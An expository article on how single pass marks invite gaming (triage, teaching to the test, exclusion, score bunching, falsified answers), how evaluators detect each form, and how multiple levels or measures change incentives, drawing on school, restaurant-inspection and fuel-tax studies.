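# Replacing one pass mark with several measures and levels: effects on gaming

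## What a single pass mark rewards

A pass mark, or threshold, is a single cut-off on one measure that separates success from failure. A measure is any recorded quantity used to judge performance, such as the share of pupils who reach a given grade, the share of patients a hospital treats within a time limit, a bank's capital ratio, or an AI system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Governments, regulators and companies make money, reputation or permission depend on reaching these cut-offs. People whose results fall short then have a reason to reach the cut-off in the easiest way they can, which is not always to do better work.

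Gaming means raising a reported result without a matching improvement in what the result is meant to measure. A common proposal for reducing it is to replace a single pass mark with several measures, several levels (ordered bands of results on a measure), or both. Direct evidence that this works is thin and mixed. Much of the case rests on reasoning about incentives, starting with the behavior that a single pass mark rewards.

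### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks were looking for a quantity of money they could steer to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the money stock) that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could account for some of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated as a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He intended it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and claimed only limited evidence for it. McIntyre (2000)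 repeats one explanation of the monetary case, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset.

*'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, contains the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was about a tendency in statistical relationships.

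Campbell's law came out of research on whether social programmes work. In a 1970s paper later reprinted in a journal, the American social scientist Donald Campbell (2011) proposed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He made the claim for "at least" the United States and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

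Campbell's version usefully separates damage to the number from damage to the work. His example is police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves. Officers under pressure could leave a complaint off the books until they had solved the crime, which is the plainest form of gaming. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell drew on, believed that many of these confessions were false. This practice raises the clearance rate but makes the justice system itself worse.

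Distortion is any shift of effort that a measure causes and that harms the wider purpose, whether or not anyone cheats. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper on performance measurement, as summarized by Martin, describes production managers whose output was real but who neglected repairs and maintenance because their superiors cared about monthly output records.

Real improvement should show up beyond a single test. The US National Research Council's review *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) defines good test preparation as teaching that leads pupils to master the whole range of knowledge that a test represents. Their scores rise as a by-product, and they also do better on other tests and outside school, whereas bad preparation raises only the score on that test.

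### Six pupils and a pass mark of 50

Suppose six pupils score 20, 35, 48, 49, 60 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 50. Two of them pass. If the pupil at 48 gains two points and the pupil at 49 gains one, the pass rate doubles but the average rises by only half a point. Other changes to the same scores also affect the pass rate and the average very differently.

| What happens | Pass rate | Average score |
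|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 33% | 48.7 |
| The pupils at 48 and 49 rise to 50 | 67% | 49.2 |
| The pupil at 20 rises to 49 | 33% | 53.5 |
| The pupil at 80 falls to 50 | 33% | 43.7 |
| The pupil at 20 misses the test | 40% | 54.4 |
| An easier paper adds 3 points to every score | 67% | 51.7 |

A school's pass rate doesn't change if its weakest pupil gains 29 points but still fails, or if its strongest pupil loses 30 points but still passes. More generally, the National Research Council says that an incentive based on the mean encourages schools to raise any score they can, while one based on a minimum standard encourages them to work on pupils just below the line and to keep those just above it from slipping.

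Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who can push up the inputs to a scoring formula at a cost. In one version of the model, a false gain of *a* points costs (*c*/2)*a*², so each further point costs more than the last. If every point earns a reward *b*, the best choice is *a* = *b*/*c*, which is the same for everyone, whatever their true score.

With the same costs, a pass mark replaces the reward per point with a lump sum *V* for each pupil who reaches the line and nothing otherwise. Closing a gap of *d* points costs (*c*/2)*d*², which is worthwhile only if *d* is smaller than √(2*V*/*c*). With *c* = 1 and *V* = 18, the limit is 6 points. The school lifts the pupils at 48 and 49, by three points in total, and leaves the other four alone. With a reward of half a unit per point instead, it adds half a point to each of the six, which is also three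 points in total, and the pass rate stays at 33%. The gains in the model are false, but the arithmetic is the same for honest teaching whose cost rises in this way.

### Ways over the line

Triage means concentrating effort on cases near a cut-off and neglecting those far above or below it, as when a teacher gives extra lessons to the pupils at 48 and 49 and none to the pupil at 20. The National Research Council cites evidence of it from Texas and from a study of Chicago schools, and notes that some teachers who taught this way worried about its effect on their highest and lowest achievers. Triage is hard to classify because it doesn't require cheating. The two pupils may really have learned three points' worth of mathematics, and a pass rate of 67% is an accurate count of those who reached 50. But a reader would be wrong to take its doubling as a measure of how much the school has improved.

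Teachers can also teach only what the test covers, as when a class memorises the two common Pythagorean ratios and never learns the theorem. Every test covers only a sample of its subject. The National Research Council gives the hypothetical example of a test that covers three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics. If teachers move lesson time out of the remaining quarter, scores rise while knowledge of that quarter stalls or declines, and the scores do not show this. The Council also reports a study in which researchers gave pupils in a large district an old test four years after a new one had replaced it. Performance on the new test had risen, but performance on the old one had dropped. Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect a rise in the quality being measured.

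Teaching to the test can become cheating. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the contract defined the goal as a better score on that one test. The experiment had no pass mark, so the cheating did not depend on one.

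Schools can also change who counts, for example by encouraging the weakest pupil to stay at home on the day of the test. In the table, this raises the pass rate from 33% to 40% and the average by nearly six points, far more than the honest work on the pupils at 48 and 49 did. Using an average therefore doesn't prevent schools from excluding pupils. The No Child Left Behind Act, the American school law of 2001, required schools to test 95 percent of each sizeable group of pupils, which rules out the crudest version of this tactic. Other services can select their cases at the start. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, they worked on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as creaming. Martin gives Ridgway's example of investigators with a quota of eight cases a month, who picked quick cases as the month ran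 out and left urgent, harder ones waiting.

A school that may enter its pupils for either of two examinations picks the more lenient one to meet its target. Goodhart observed that authorities also often want to show that their targets have been met, and may be lenient about manipulation they have noticed. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when at least 29 American states adopted minimum competency tests, many of which pupils had to pass to graduate. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes low pass marks and numerous chances to retake, and the same slide from ambitious goals to growing flexibility in later policies. If luck on the day is independent from one sitting to the next, a pupil with a 40% chance of passing at any one sitting has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three, without learning anything in between.

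The last route is to falsify the result, as when a police officer records a serious crime as a lesser one. Campbell thought it well documented that the main effect of President Nixon's publicised crackdown on crime was to make police forces under-record and downgrade crimes.

### More levels, more measures or more kinds of consequence

Proposals to replace a pass mark often conflate changes that address different parts of the problem. Even the term "multiple measures" is used loosely. The National Research Council points out that people sometimes apply it to repeated attempts at the same test, which don't broaden what is measured. The effects of each change described below are inferences from incentives, not research findings.

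Adding levels to one measure affects triage. In the six-pupil example, a second line at 40 would put the pupil at 35 five points from a line instead of fifteen. If crossing it earns the same reward, she now falls inside the six-point limit. The pupil at 20 is still outside it, and the pupil at 60 is still safe to ignore unless a line is added above her. Extra levels therefore spread attention over more pupils, but each new line creates its own near misses. They don't change which three-quarters of the subject the test samples, who decides which pupils sit it, or who keeps the records.

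Adding measures can reduce narrow teaching if the new measure covers something the old one missed. The model of Hennessy and Goodhart gives this some theoretical support. With the squared costs used above, false gains inflate the final score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights on its inputs. Two inputs that are equally hard to manipulate, each with half the weight, therefore produce half the inflation of a single input with all the weight. This assumes that people have to manipulate each input separately. A trick that raises both at once, such as keeping the weakest pupils away from two tests on the same day, is no harder with two measures than with one. And if each measure has its own pass mark, the school has two sets of borderline pupils to attend to.

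Early writers disagreed about how much adding measures would help. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, wanted governments to judge programmes by "multiple imperfect criteria". In his later paper he still assumed that several indicators would ease the corruption problem, though he acknowledged that Ridgway doubted it. According to Martin, Ridgway worried that several separate measures leave each person to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining the measures into a weighted total settles the trade-off, but Ridgway found that this had bad effects too. A weighted total that the US Air Force used brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

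Softer consequences reduce the pressure behind every kind of gaming. A school just under the line might get an inspection or extra teachers instead of a sanction. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. But softer consequences have limits. In the pass-mark calculation, cutting the reward to a quarter only halves the reach, from six points to three, so the pupils at 48 and 49 are still the ones worth coaching. The test is also no broader than before, and a smaller reward weakens the incentive to improve honestly.

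### Why pass marks persist

Pass marks are common despite these problems, partly because readers want a short summary. "Four in six passed" is easier to understand and repeat than "the mean was 49.2". According to the National Research Council, education officials adopted performance standards to give policy makers and the public a summary that they could interpret more easily than a scale score. It is doubtful that the standards achieve this, because different methods and different panels of judges often set the line in very different places. One prominent researcher concluded that labels such as "proficient" had become meaningless.

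Pass marks are also cheap to run and leave officials little discretion. Although Campbell was pessimistic about indicators, he recommended strict score cut-offs for admission to programmes with more eligible applicants than places. He expected low running costs and a fairer procedure, and he noted that administrators resisted because they liked being free to make exceptions. The score did not have to be accurate for this purpose, since an unreliable one made admission something like a lottery. The same rigidity makes a cut-off usable in law, because a legislature can write a number into a statute, an official can apply it to everyone alike, and a person who fails can check the calculation.

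Some decisions are yes or no. A pupil moves on to the next unit or repeats this one, and a school grants a diploma or withholds it. In *Why Measure Performance?*, Behn lists eight purposes managers have for measuring, including to control, to motivate and to learn, and argues that no single measure suits them all. A score that is good enough for deciding whether to admit a pupil may be a poor guide to how to teach.

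A yes-or-no decision can also rest on more than one number. The professional standards for educational testing, which the National Research Council cites, advise against making important decisions on a single test score. If a pupil fails a high school exit exam, other test scores or samples of her work can show whether she has mastered the material.

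## Finding out how a pass mark is being gamed

Anyone replacing a pass mark first needs to know how people are gaming it, because extra levels won't stop a teacher from changing answer sheets, and tighter security won't make her spend more time with her weakest pupils. Five checks cover the main possibilities. An evaluator can look at who is missing from the results, compare gains at different distances from the cut-off, compare the official result with an audit measure (a second measure of the same quality, on which little or nothing depends), look for results that cluster just above the pass mark, and search the records for signs of alteration. Much of the evidence on these checks comes from American schools, and a surprising amount of it from Chicago.

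### Who is missing

This check comes first because missing people distort the results of all the other checks. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, 95 sit the test and 57 pass. The school reports a pass rate of 60%, but an evaluator who counts the five absentees as failures gets 57%. So a school can meet No Child Left Behind's requirement to test 95% of pupils and still report a rate three percentage points too high. The evaluator should then compare the absentees' earlier scores with everyone else's. Pupils who miss school tend to be weaker anyway, so a gap between the two groups is weak evidence of gaming unless it has widened since the pass rate began to carry consequences.

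Schools can keep weak pupils out of the results in less obvious ways than having them stay at home on test day. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that after Chicago raised the stakes on its tests in 1996, schools placed more pupils in special education and made more pupils repeat a grade before they reached one in which the test decided promotion. An evaluator who checked only test-day attendance would have missed both changes. To catch them, an evaluator can fix the list of pupils before the school has a reason to change it, then account for every pupil on it. This doesn't show the school's motive, since some children placed in special education need it, and it can't detect a school that turns weak applicants away before they join the list.

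### Gains by distance from the line

*Accountability Incentives*, an Education Next article by the education researcher Matthew Springer, quotes Jennifer Booher-Jennings's account of a consultant who told teachers to sort their pupils by color. Green meant pupils sure to pass, yellow meant those who could pass with a little help, and red meant the hopeless cases and the children whose scores didn't count. Teachers were to concentrate on the yellow group. Accounts like this are good evidence that some schools practised triage deliberately, but they can't establish how many did so or how much it harmed the other pupils.

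To find out how a pass mark is being gamed, researchers group pupils by how far their earlier scores were from the cut-off and compare each group's gains. Raw gains are misleading because of regression to the mean. On a test where luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, pupils who score 20 points below average will on average score only 16 below on an equivalent test. They appear to gain four points without learning anything, while pupils 20 points above average appear to lose four. A school could therefore neglect its weakest pupils and still show healthy gains for them. Evaluators need to compare each group with pupils who started from the same scores and took the same test when little depended on the results.

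*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) makes two such comparisons in Chicago. In 1996 the district began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and requiring minimum scores for promotion out of the third, sixth and eighth grades. In 2002 No Child Left Behind attached consequences to the Illinois state test, which Chicago pupils had been taking since 1999 with much less at stake. For the 1996 reform, the paper compares fifth graders who took the district's test in 1998 with those who took it in 1996. For No Child Left Behind, it compares fifth graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who took it in 2001.

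They first used the earlier cohort to work out the fifth-grade score that normally followed a given pair of third-grade scores in reading and mathematics. They then predicted a score for each pupil in the later cohort and subtracted it from the pupil's actual score. Regression to the mean affects both cohorts equally, so the subtraction removes it. Finally, they sorted pupils into deciles (ten equal groups) by third-grade performance and averaged the differences within each.

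Neal and Schanzenbach found that, after both reforms, pupils in the middle of the distribution made clear gains in reading and mathematics. Pupils in roughly the bottom fifth did no better than similar pupils had done before the stakes rose. Pupils at the top gained in some comparisons but not in others. Triage should produce this pattern in a district where the pass mark was well out of reach of the weakest pupils.

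It could also mean that low-scoring children are simply harder to help, or that the tests were too difficult to measure what they had learned. Results from the sixth grade partly address these possibilities. After 1996, sixth graders faced a promotion requirement low enough for many weak pupils to meet, and their gains extended further down the score distribution than those of fifth graders. The economists concluded that where the pass mark is set affects which children get the teacher's time.

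The design has its own weaknesses. Any other change in Chicago between cohorts that helped average pupils most would look like triage. The researchers also had only test scores and never observed how teachers divided their time. Finally, a gain on the high-stakes test may be score inflation, which has to be checked with the audit measure.

### Why other researchers found no triage

Springer looked for the same pattern in a western state and didn't find it. He had mathematics scores for about 300,000 pupils in grades 3 to 8 from 2002–03 to 2004–05. The state tested every child in the fall and again in the spring, and teachers received a projection of each child's spring result within days of the fall test, so they had all the information they needed for triage. Under No Child Left Behind, a school failed for the year if too few of its pupils, or too few in any sizeable subgroup, reached the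 proficient level. Springer expected schools that had just failed to concentrate on pupils near that level.

In those schools the lowest-performing pupils gained most, about 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). That was roughly twice the gain of pupils expected to finish just below the line. Pupils already above the line did better than similar pupils in schools that had passed.

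In *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, Ballou and Springer (2017) compared mathematics scores in a grade before and after it began to count under NCLB. They could do this because states had phased the law in and had some choice about which grades counted first. They generally found no evidence that pupils near the standard gained at the expense of those far below it, but found inconsistent signs of a trade-off with high-scoring pupils.

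Lauen and Gaddis (2012) report in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* that research in Washington State matched the Chicago result, while several other quantitative studies found no special gain for students in the middle.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as triage. Springer looked for pupils near the pass mark doing better than expected while pupils further above and below it did worse. In Chicago, the weakest pupils did not improve while others did, which under a strict definition could be called unequal improvement rather than triage.

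The choice of comparison matters more. To deal with regression to the mean, Springer divided pupils into twenty groups by fall score and measured each child's gain against the others in the same group. This works well for comparing one school with another, but if every school in the state had favored pupils near the line, the average for that group would also have risen, and the method would have removed the effect. His result is therefore good evidence that failing schools did not triage more than other schools, but much weaker evidence that schools in general did not triage. The Chicago comparison with earlier cohorts avoids this problem, and Ballou and Springer's comparison largely does too. However, a school could already have been coaching pupils in a grade that would count the following year, which would shrink any difference Ballou and Springer could find.

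The settings also differed greatly. The state Springer studied was 83 percent white and mostly rural, with small schools, and he cautions against generalizing from it. Its standard was often easy to reach. The share of pupils who met it in mathematics ranged from 53 percent in eighth grade in 2003 to 90 percent in fourth grade in 2005. A teacher in a small school where only one child in ten is failing can give extra help to every child who needs it, but a teacher in a large city school where half the class is far below the line has to choose which children to help.

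North Carolina raised its standards in mathematics in 2006 and in reading in 2008, which came close to a test of this explanation. The share of pupils reaching the standard fell from 89 to 64 percent in mathematics and from 88 to 59 percent in reading. Lauen and Gaddis used records on about 500,000 pupils to examine whether a failed school rating affected scores differently after the standards rose. They compared successive cohorts within the same schools and separated pupils near grade level from those at least half a standard deviation above or below it.

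After the mathematics standard rose, the effect of a failed rating increased by 0.216 standard deviations for pupils near grade level, 0.147 for pupils well below it and 0.105 for pupils well above it. The effect was weaker in reading. Pupils near grade level gained 0.068, high achievers gained essentially nothing, and the gain for low achievers did not differ reliably from the gain for pupils near grade level.

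These are early figures from a conference paper. The published version, *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2016), also reports that the gaps widened, but describes the overall evidence on low achievers under the federal law as mixed. The studies suggest that triage happens but depends on local conditions, and is most likely where many pupils are below the pass mark and some are too far below to reach it. An evaluator therefore can't assume triage is happening just because there is a pass mark, or rule it out because a study in another state found none.

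### The same pupils on a second test

In Houston, researchers could follow pupils on two tests, a high-stakes one that decided schools' ratings and another that did not. Jennings and Sohn (2014), in *Measure for Measure*, found that under accountability pressure teachers focused on the pupils closest to proficiency, and that the difficulty of the standard determined who those pupils were. A summary on The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes opposite patterns in mathematics and reading between 2001 and 2004. Fewer pupils passed mathematics than reading, so the pupils near the mathematics pass mark were relatively strong. In mathematics, higher performers improved on the high-stakes test while lower performers fell back. In reading, where the borderline pupils were relatively weak, the reverse happened.

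Neither pattern appeared on the low-stakes tests of similar skills. Jennings and Sohn's explanation is that teachers working with borderline pupils concentrated on skills specific to the official test, which helped little on another test. Such skills might include knowing how the official test phrases its questions or which topics it repeats. They call this kind of teaching instructional triage, and they offer suggestive evidence that it was most pronounced in the lowest-performing schools. They found that pressure did not change inequality on the low-stakes tests, which does not mean that nobody learned anything. But if the extra attention produced mostly test-specific skill, official scores overstate both how much the pupils who received it gained and how much the others lost.

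*Accountability, inequality, and achievement* provides more direct evidence of inflated scores. In the large urban district studied, pressure under the federal law was associated with higher scores on the state mathematics test and lower scores on an audit test. Jacob's work on Chicago suggests similar inflation. Scores on the district's high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, but younger pupils did not improve on a state test that carried low stakes at the time.

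Two tests never cover exactly the same material, though. If the official test includes more geometry and teachers teach more of it in response, scores on an audit test with little geometry won't rise, even though pupils have learned something worth knowing. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result. The evaluator should therefore measure how the gap between the two tests' scores changes, because a constant difference in difficulty or effort cancels out. Looking at individual questions also helps. If pupils improve on fractions only when the question takes its usual form, a difference in syllabus is no longer a plausible explanation.

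The audit measure can also miss gaming that raises both results, as excluding the weakest pupils does.

### Scores that pile up at the boundary

Bunching is an unusual pile-up of results just on the favorable side of a cut-off. New York City grades restaurants on hygiene by adding up points for violations, so lower scores are better. A restaurant with 0 to 13 points gets an A, one with 14 to 27 a B, and one with 28 or more a C, and the owner must post the grade where customers can see it. A kitchen with 13 points and one with 14 are practically the same, so without pressure to get an A, the two scores should be about equally common.

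In *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections across ten jurisdictions. He found that New York scores clustered at the last values that still earned an A, with far fewer just beyond them. An inspector who has counted 14 points, just too many for an A, can avoid an argument by overlooking one small violation or scoring it more leniently. Ho also found that a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. The cutoff therefore separated many restaurants by noise and inspectors' discretion.

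To estimate the size of the effect, an evaluator fits a smooth curve to the scores further from the boundary and compares it with the actual counts near the boundary. Suppose the curve predicts 100 restaurants at each score from 12 to 15, but the records contain 150 at 12, 150 at 13, 50 at 14 and 50 at 15. About 100 restaurants appear to have crossed the boundary. Real figures are messier because inspectors award points in lumps, which makes some totals common even without gaming. Comparing the distribution with one from before the grades existed, under the same point schedule, helps to separate gaming from the effect of lumpy scoring.

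A clear pile-up of scores just inside the A range can come from inspectors using their discretion or from restaurant owners cleaning just enough to earn an A. Some of those owners will have made their kitchens safer. Re-inspections, photographs or a comparison between inspectors can help to tell these causes apart. If the pile-up appears for some inspectors but not for others assigned similar restaurants, the inspectors' discretion is the more likely cause.

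It is also a mistake to treat a smooth distribution of scores as proof that no one is gaming the pass mark. Scores bunch only when someone can aim at an exact score or adjust it afterwards. A teacher who coaches borderline pupils for a machine-marked test can do neither, since luck on the day will scatter their scores across several points on both sides of the pass mark. Even heavy triage may therefore produce no bunching. Bunching is also hard to recognise if scoring has become so generous that almost everyone passes, as Ho found in San Diego, where almost every restaurant had an A.

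### Answer sheets that look wrong

The best-known method for detecting altered answers also comes from Chicago. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used answer sheets from the city's elementary schools to look for classrooms that were unusual in two separate ways.

They looked first at how each class's scores changed from year to year. Real learning mostly lasts, so a class that makes a large gain one year should keep most of it. If a teacher has filled in correct answers, the children haven't learned the material, and their scores fall back in the next grade. An unusually large gain followed by an unusually small one is therefore suspicious, though a good teacher followed by a bad one, or luck in a small class, can produce the same pattern.

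The second sign was in the answers themselves. Jacob and Levitt combined four statistics:

- how unlikely it was that several pupils would give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions
- how closely pupils' answers agreed across the whole test
- how unevenly that agreement was spread over the questions, since a teacher in a hurry may change only one stretch of the paper
- whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other pupils who had the same total score

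Students in an honest class may give the same run of answers because their teacher taught that topic well, or badly. But honest classes with suspicious answers have little reason to show suspicious score changes too. If the two were independent, then among 1,000 honest classrooms, 50 would be in the top 5 percent for suspicious answers and 50 for suspicious score changes, but only two or three would be in both groups. Jacob and Levitt estimated the amount of cheating from how many more classrooms were in both groups than chance would produce. They concluded that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

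The researchers were able to check their method in 2002, when the school district retested about 120 classrooms under closer supervision. These included classes the method had flagged, classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and classes chosen at random. Jacob and Levitt reported in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) that scores fell sharply in the flagged classes but held up in the classes with large, unsuspicious gains. This is strong confirmation for a statistical detection method. The retest also cleared some effective teachers whom the district might have accused if it had looked only at large gains.

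The method is designed to detect large, clumsy alterations. It will probably miss a teacher who changes a few scattered answers on a few papers, gives the class ten extra minutes, or gives hints to individual pupils. The fall in scores may also not appear if next year's teacher cheats too. The estimate is therefore a minimum. In a field where people record results as free text or a single number, there may be no answer pattern to analyse, so the evaluator has to retest a random sample instead.

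### Matching the remedy to the pattern

Evaluators will rarely have data as good as Chicago's for all five checks. But even partial results can rule out a remedy, and results from several checks together are more informative than any single one.

| What the evaluator finds | Most likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People near the line gain more than similar people did before the stakes, on both the official and the audit measure | Triage with some real improvement | The levels, or a reward for progress at every point |
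| People near the line gain more, but only on the official measure | Triage combined with test-specific coaching | The measures first, then the levels |
| Gains are widespread on the official measure and absent from the audit measure | Narrow teaching and score inflation | The measures |
| Results pile up where the scorer has discretion | Lenient or altered scoring | Enforcement, starting with who does the scoring |
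| The missing people have increasingly poor earlier results | Exclusion | Enforcement, with a fixed list and a penalty for gaps |
| Answers look suspicious and gains vanish on a retest | Falsified results | Enforcement |
| Gains are widespread on both measures, with no pile-up and few people missing | Real improvement | Nothing yet |

These matches are inferences from the causes of each pattern. None of the studies above changed the design and then measured whether the gaming fell.

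Where several patterns appear together, enforcement has to come first, because falsified scores and missing pupils distort the comparisons an evaluator would use to choose new levels or measures, and would distort the new results too. New York's restaurants already had three grades when Ho found inspectors' scores bunched at the cutoff for an A, and a fourth grade would have given inspectors another cutoff at which to score generously.

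The order also matters in a case like Houston's, where borderline pupils pulled ahead of the rest on the official test, but the advantage did not carry over to the second tests. The official results alone would have been a strong argument for more levels. But more levels would have put more children near a cutoff and given their teachers a reason to offer them the same test-specific coaching.

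## Replacing one pass mark with several levels

If the checks show that pupils near a pass mark are really learning more while others miss out, the remedy is to change how credit rises with scores. Several levels spread out the credit that a pass mark awards at a single score, and a points index also lets the designer set the value of each level. An average gives the same small credit for each extra point at any score, while a growth measure gives credit for progress from each pupil's starting score. Switching between these measures changes how much credit can be gained by helping different pupils.

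### How much help each pupil attracts

The earlier calculation, in which a school helped only pupils within six points of the line, assumed that the school knew exactly what each pupil would score. In practice scores also depend on luck, such as which questions come up. Neal and Schanzenbach allow for this in the model behind their Chicago study. In its simplest form, the cost of help rises with each point, as before, and the school pays a penalty for every pupil who fails. It does best to keep helping a pupil until the cost of one more point equals the penalty multiplied by the chance that this point will turn a fail into a pass:

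*C*′(*h*) = *V* × *f*(*k* − *m* − *h*)

Here *h* is the help in points, *C*′(*h*) is the cost of one more point, *V* is the penalty avoided, *k* is the cut-off and *m* is the score the pupil would get on average without help. The density of the test noise, *f*, is roughly the chance that luck moves a score by a given amount, rounded to the nearest point. It is highest at zero because small effects of luck are more common than large ones.

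With the same costs and stake of 18 as before, and noise that has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the school now gives the pupil at 49 about 0.7 points of help, the pupil at 60 about 0.4, and the pupil at 35 about 0.2. The pupil at 60 gets some help because she could fail on a bad day. The weakest and strongest pupils, at 20 and 80, still get less than 0.01 points each.

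North Carolina's school records from 1997 to 2005 show the pattern that this kind of model predicts. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2015), in *Incentive Design in Education*, used scores from before No Child Left Behind to predict how each pupil would do, then measured how far each prediction was from the pass mark. Before the law took effect, the difference between actual and predicted scores was about the same at every distance. Afterwards, the difference was largest where the incentive should have been strongest and smaller on either side. The economists also checked whether schools were simply favoring pupils in the middle of the range, wherever the pass mark was, and found that distance from the pass mark did matter.

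The model assumes that a teacher can direct help to one pupil at a time. Macartney and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which a teacher has to make the same effort for the whole class. That effort then depends on how far the class average is from the average target, so the neglect would affect whole classes.

### One cut-off against three

We can use the same densities to compare designs. If a pass at 50 earns one unit of credit and the noise is again 10, one point of help adds about 0.0399 to the expected credit of a pupil at 50, which is about 90 times the 0.00044 it adds for a pupil at 20.

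If three cut-offs, at 30, 50 and 70, replace the pass mark and each is worth a third of a unit, the pupil at 50 is at one cut-off and 20 points from each of the others. The densities at those distances are 0.0399, 0.0054 and 0.0054, and a third of their sum is 0.0169. The pupil at 20 is now ten points from the nearest cut-off, and her figure rises to 0.0082. Help for the pupil at 50 is now worth only about twice as much as help for the pupil at 20.

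The table shows how much one point of help adds to expected credit. The figures above 50 mirror those below.

| Expected score | One cut-off, noise 10 | Three cut-offs, noise 10 | One cut-off, noise 2 | Three cut-offs, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0082 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| 30 | 0.0054 | 0.0151 | under 0.00001 | 0.0665 |
| 40 | 0.0242 | 0.0163 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
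| 50 | 0.0399 | 0.0169 | 0.1995 | 0.0665 |

With noise of 10, three cut-offs make help worth almost the same for every pupil from 30 to 70. But helping a pupil at 10 would still be worth only 0.0018, so the lowest cut-off has to be within reach of the weakest pupils.

On a more precise test, with noise of 2, triage is concentrated around the three cut-offs, and pupils right at 30, 50 or 70 are well worth helping. Helping a pupil at 45 is worth less than a twentieth as much as helping one at 50, and helping a pupil at 40, midway between two cut-offs, is worth practically nothing. Surprisingly, the better test makes triage worse, because luck plays a smaller part in the scores, and luck is what made it worthwhile to help pupils further from a cut-off.

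So the gaps between lines have to be judged against the noise. If lines are spaced two standard deviations of the noise apart along the whole scale, helping a pupil on a line is worth only about 3 percent more than helping one midway between two lines. If they are four standard deviations apart, it is worth 3.7 times as much. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, a spacing of two standard deviations is four points, so a 100-point scale would need about 25 levels, which is close to using an average.

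Judging schools by their pupils' average score can bring the problem back if the government sets a cut-off for that average, because an average is much less noisy than a single score. If 100 pupils' scores each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 1. A school just below the cut-off can at least get over it by helping any of its pupils.

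### What carmakers did with eleven steps

The United States' Gas Guzzler Tax charges cars with poor fuel economy in steps. From 1991 its eleven steps ran from $1,000 for a car just below 22.5 miles per gallon to $7,700 for the least efficient. The tax was $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. The rating comes from a laboratory test, and carmakers can make small changes to a car after they see preliminary results, so the rating is much closer to the precise test in the table than to the noisy one.

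In *Car Notches* (2010), Sallee and Slemrod found that 150 of the taxed models from 1991 to 2009 had ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, while 99 had ratings ending in .4. An imbalance that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. They found no such pattern among more efficient cars, which escaped the tax, or among light trucks, which were exempt. The bunching was greatest at the top step, where the tax begins. From the general shape of the distribution, they expected 57 percent of the cars within one mile per gallon of that step to be above it, but 82 percent were.

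Canada provides a cleaner test because its government announced a stepped system of taxes and rebates in March 2007, after carmakers had designed and rated that year's models. Sallee and Slemrod followed the models that were already close to a better band. Of those whose fuel economy changed the next year, 26 ended up just inside the better band and 3 just short of it.

Carmakers can gain a few tenths of a mile per gallon (mpg) with low-friction lubricants, different tires or small changes to a car's shape. These gains are at least partly real, so much of this behavior is triage rather than cheating, but it is still wasteful. The tax averages about $800 per mpg, and Sallee and Slemrod assume that each mpg is worth the same amount to society. At an average-sized step, raising a car from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg saves $800, a rate of $8,000 per mpg, while raising it from 14.5 to 14.9 saves nothing.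 A carmaker would therefore pay up to ten times the social value for some changes and turn down cheap improvements that don't reach the next step.

They estimate that these late adjustments caused a net loss of $10.50 per car in the taxed range, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70. The estimate leaves out the larger design decisions that carmakers make years earlier, and whatever a government saves by having a simpler rule.

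A published level can lead carmakers to aim just above it even when no tax depends on it. Fuel economy labels in American showrooms show whole numbers, so a car at 29.49 appears as 29 and a car at 29.50 as 30. Of 1,424 highway ratings right next to a rounding point, 791 were just above it, about 80 more than an even split would give. Sallee and Slemrod also suggest that some carmakers wanted to avoid the name "gas guzzler" as well as the tax, which might help explain why the pile-up was largest at the top step.

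### How many levels, and where

Someone who designs levels has to think about lost information, misclassification and motivation, and they don't all favor the same number.

Grouping scores into bands hides the differences between pupils in the same band. If pupils' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a single pass mark at 50 hides a quarter of the variance in those scores. Four equal bands hide about 6 percent and ten hide 1 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the first few extra bands.

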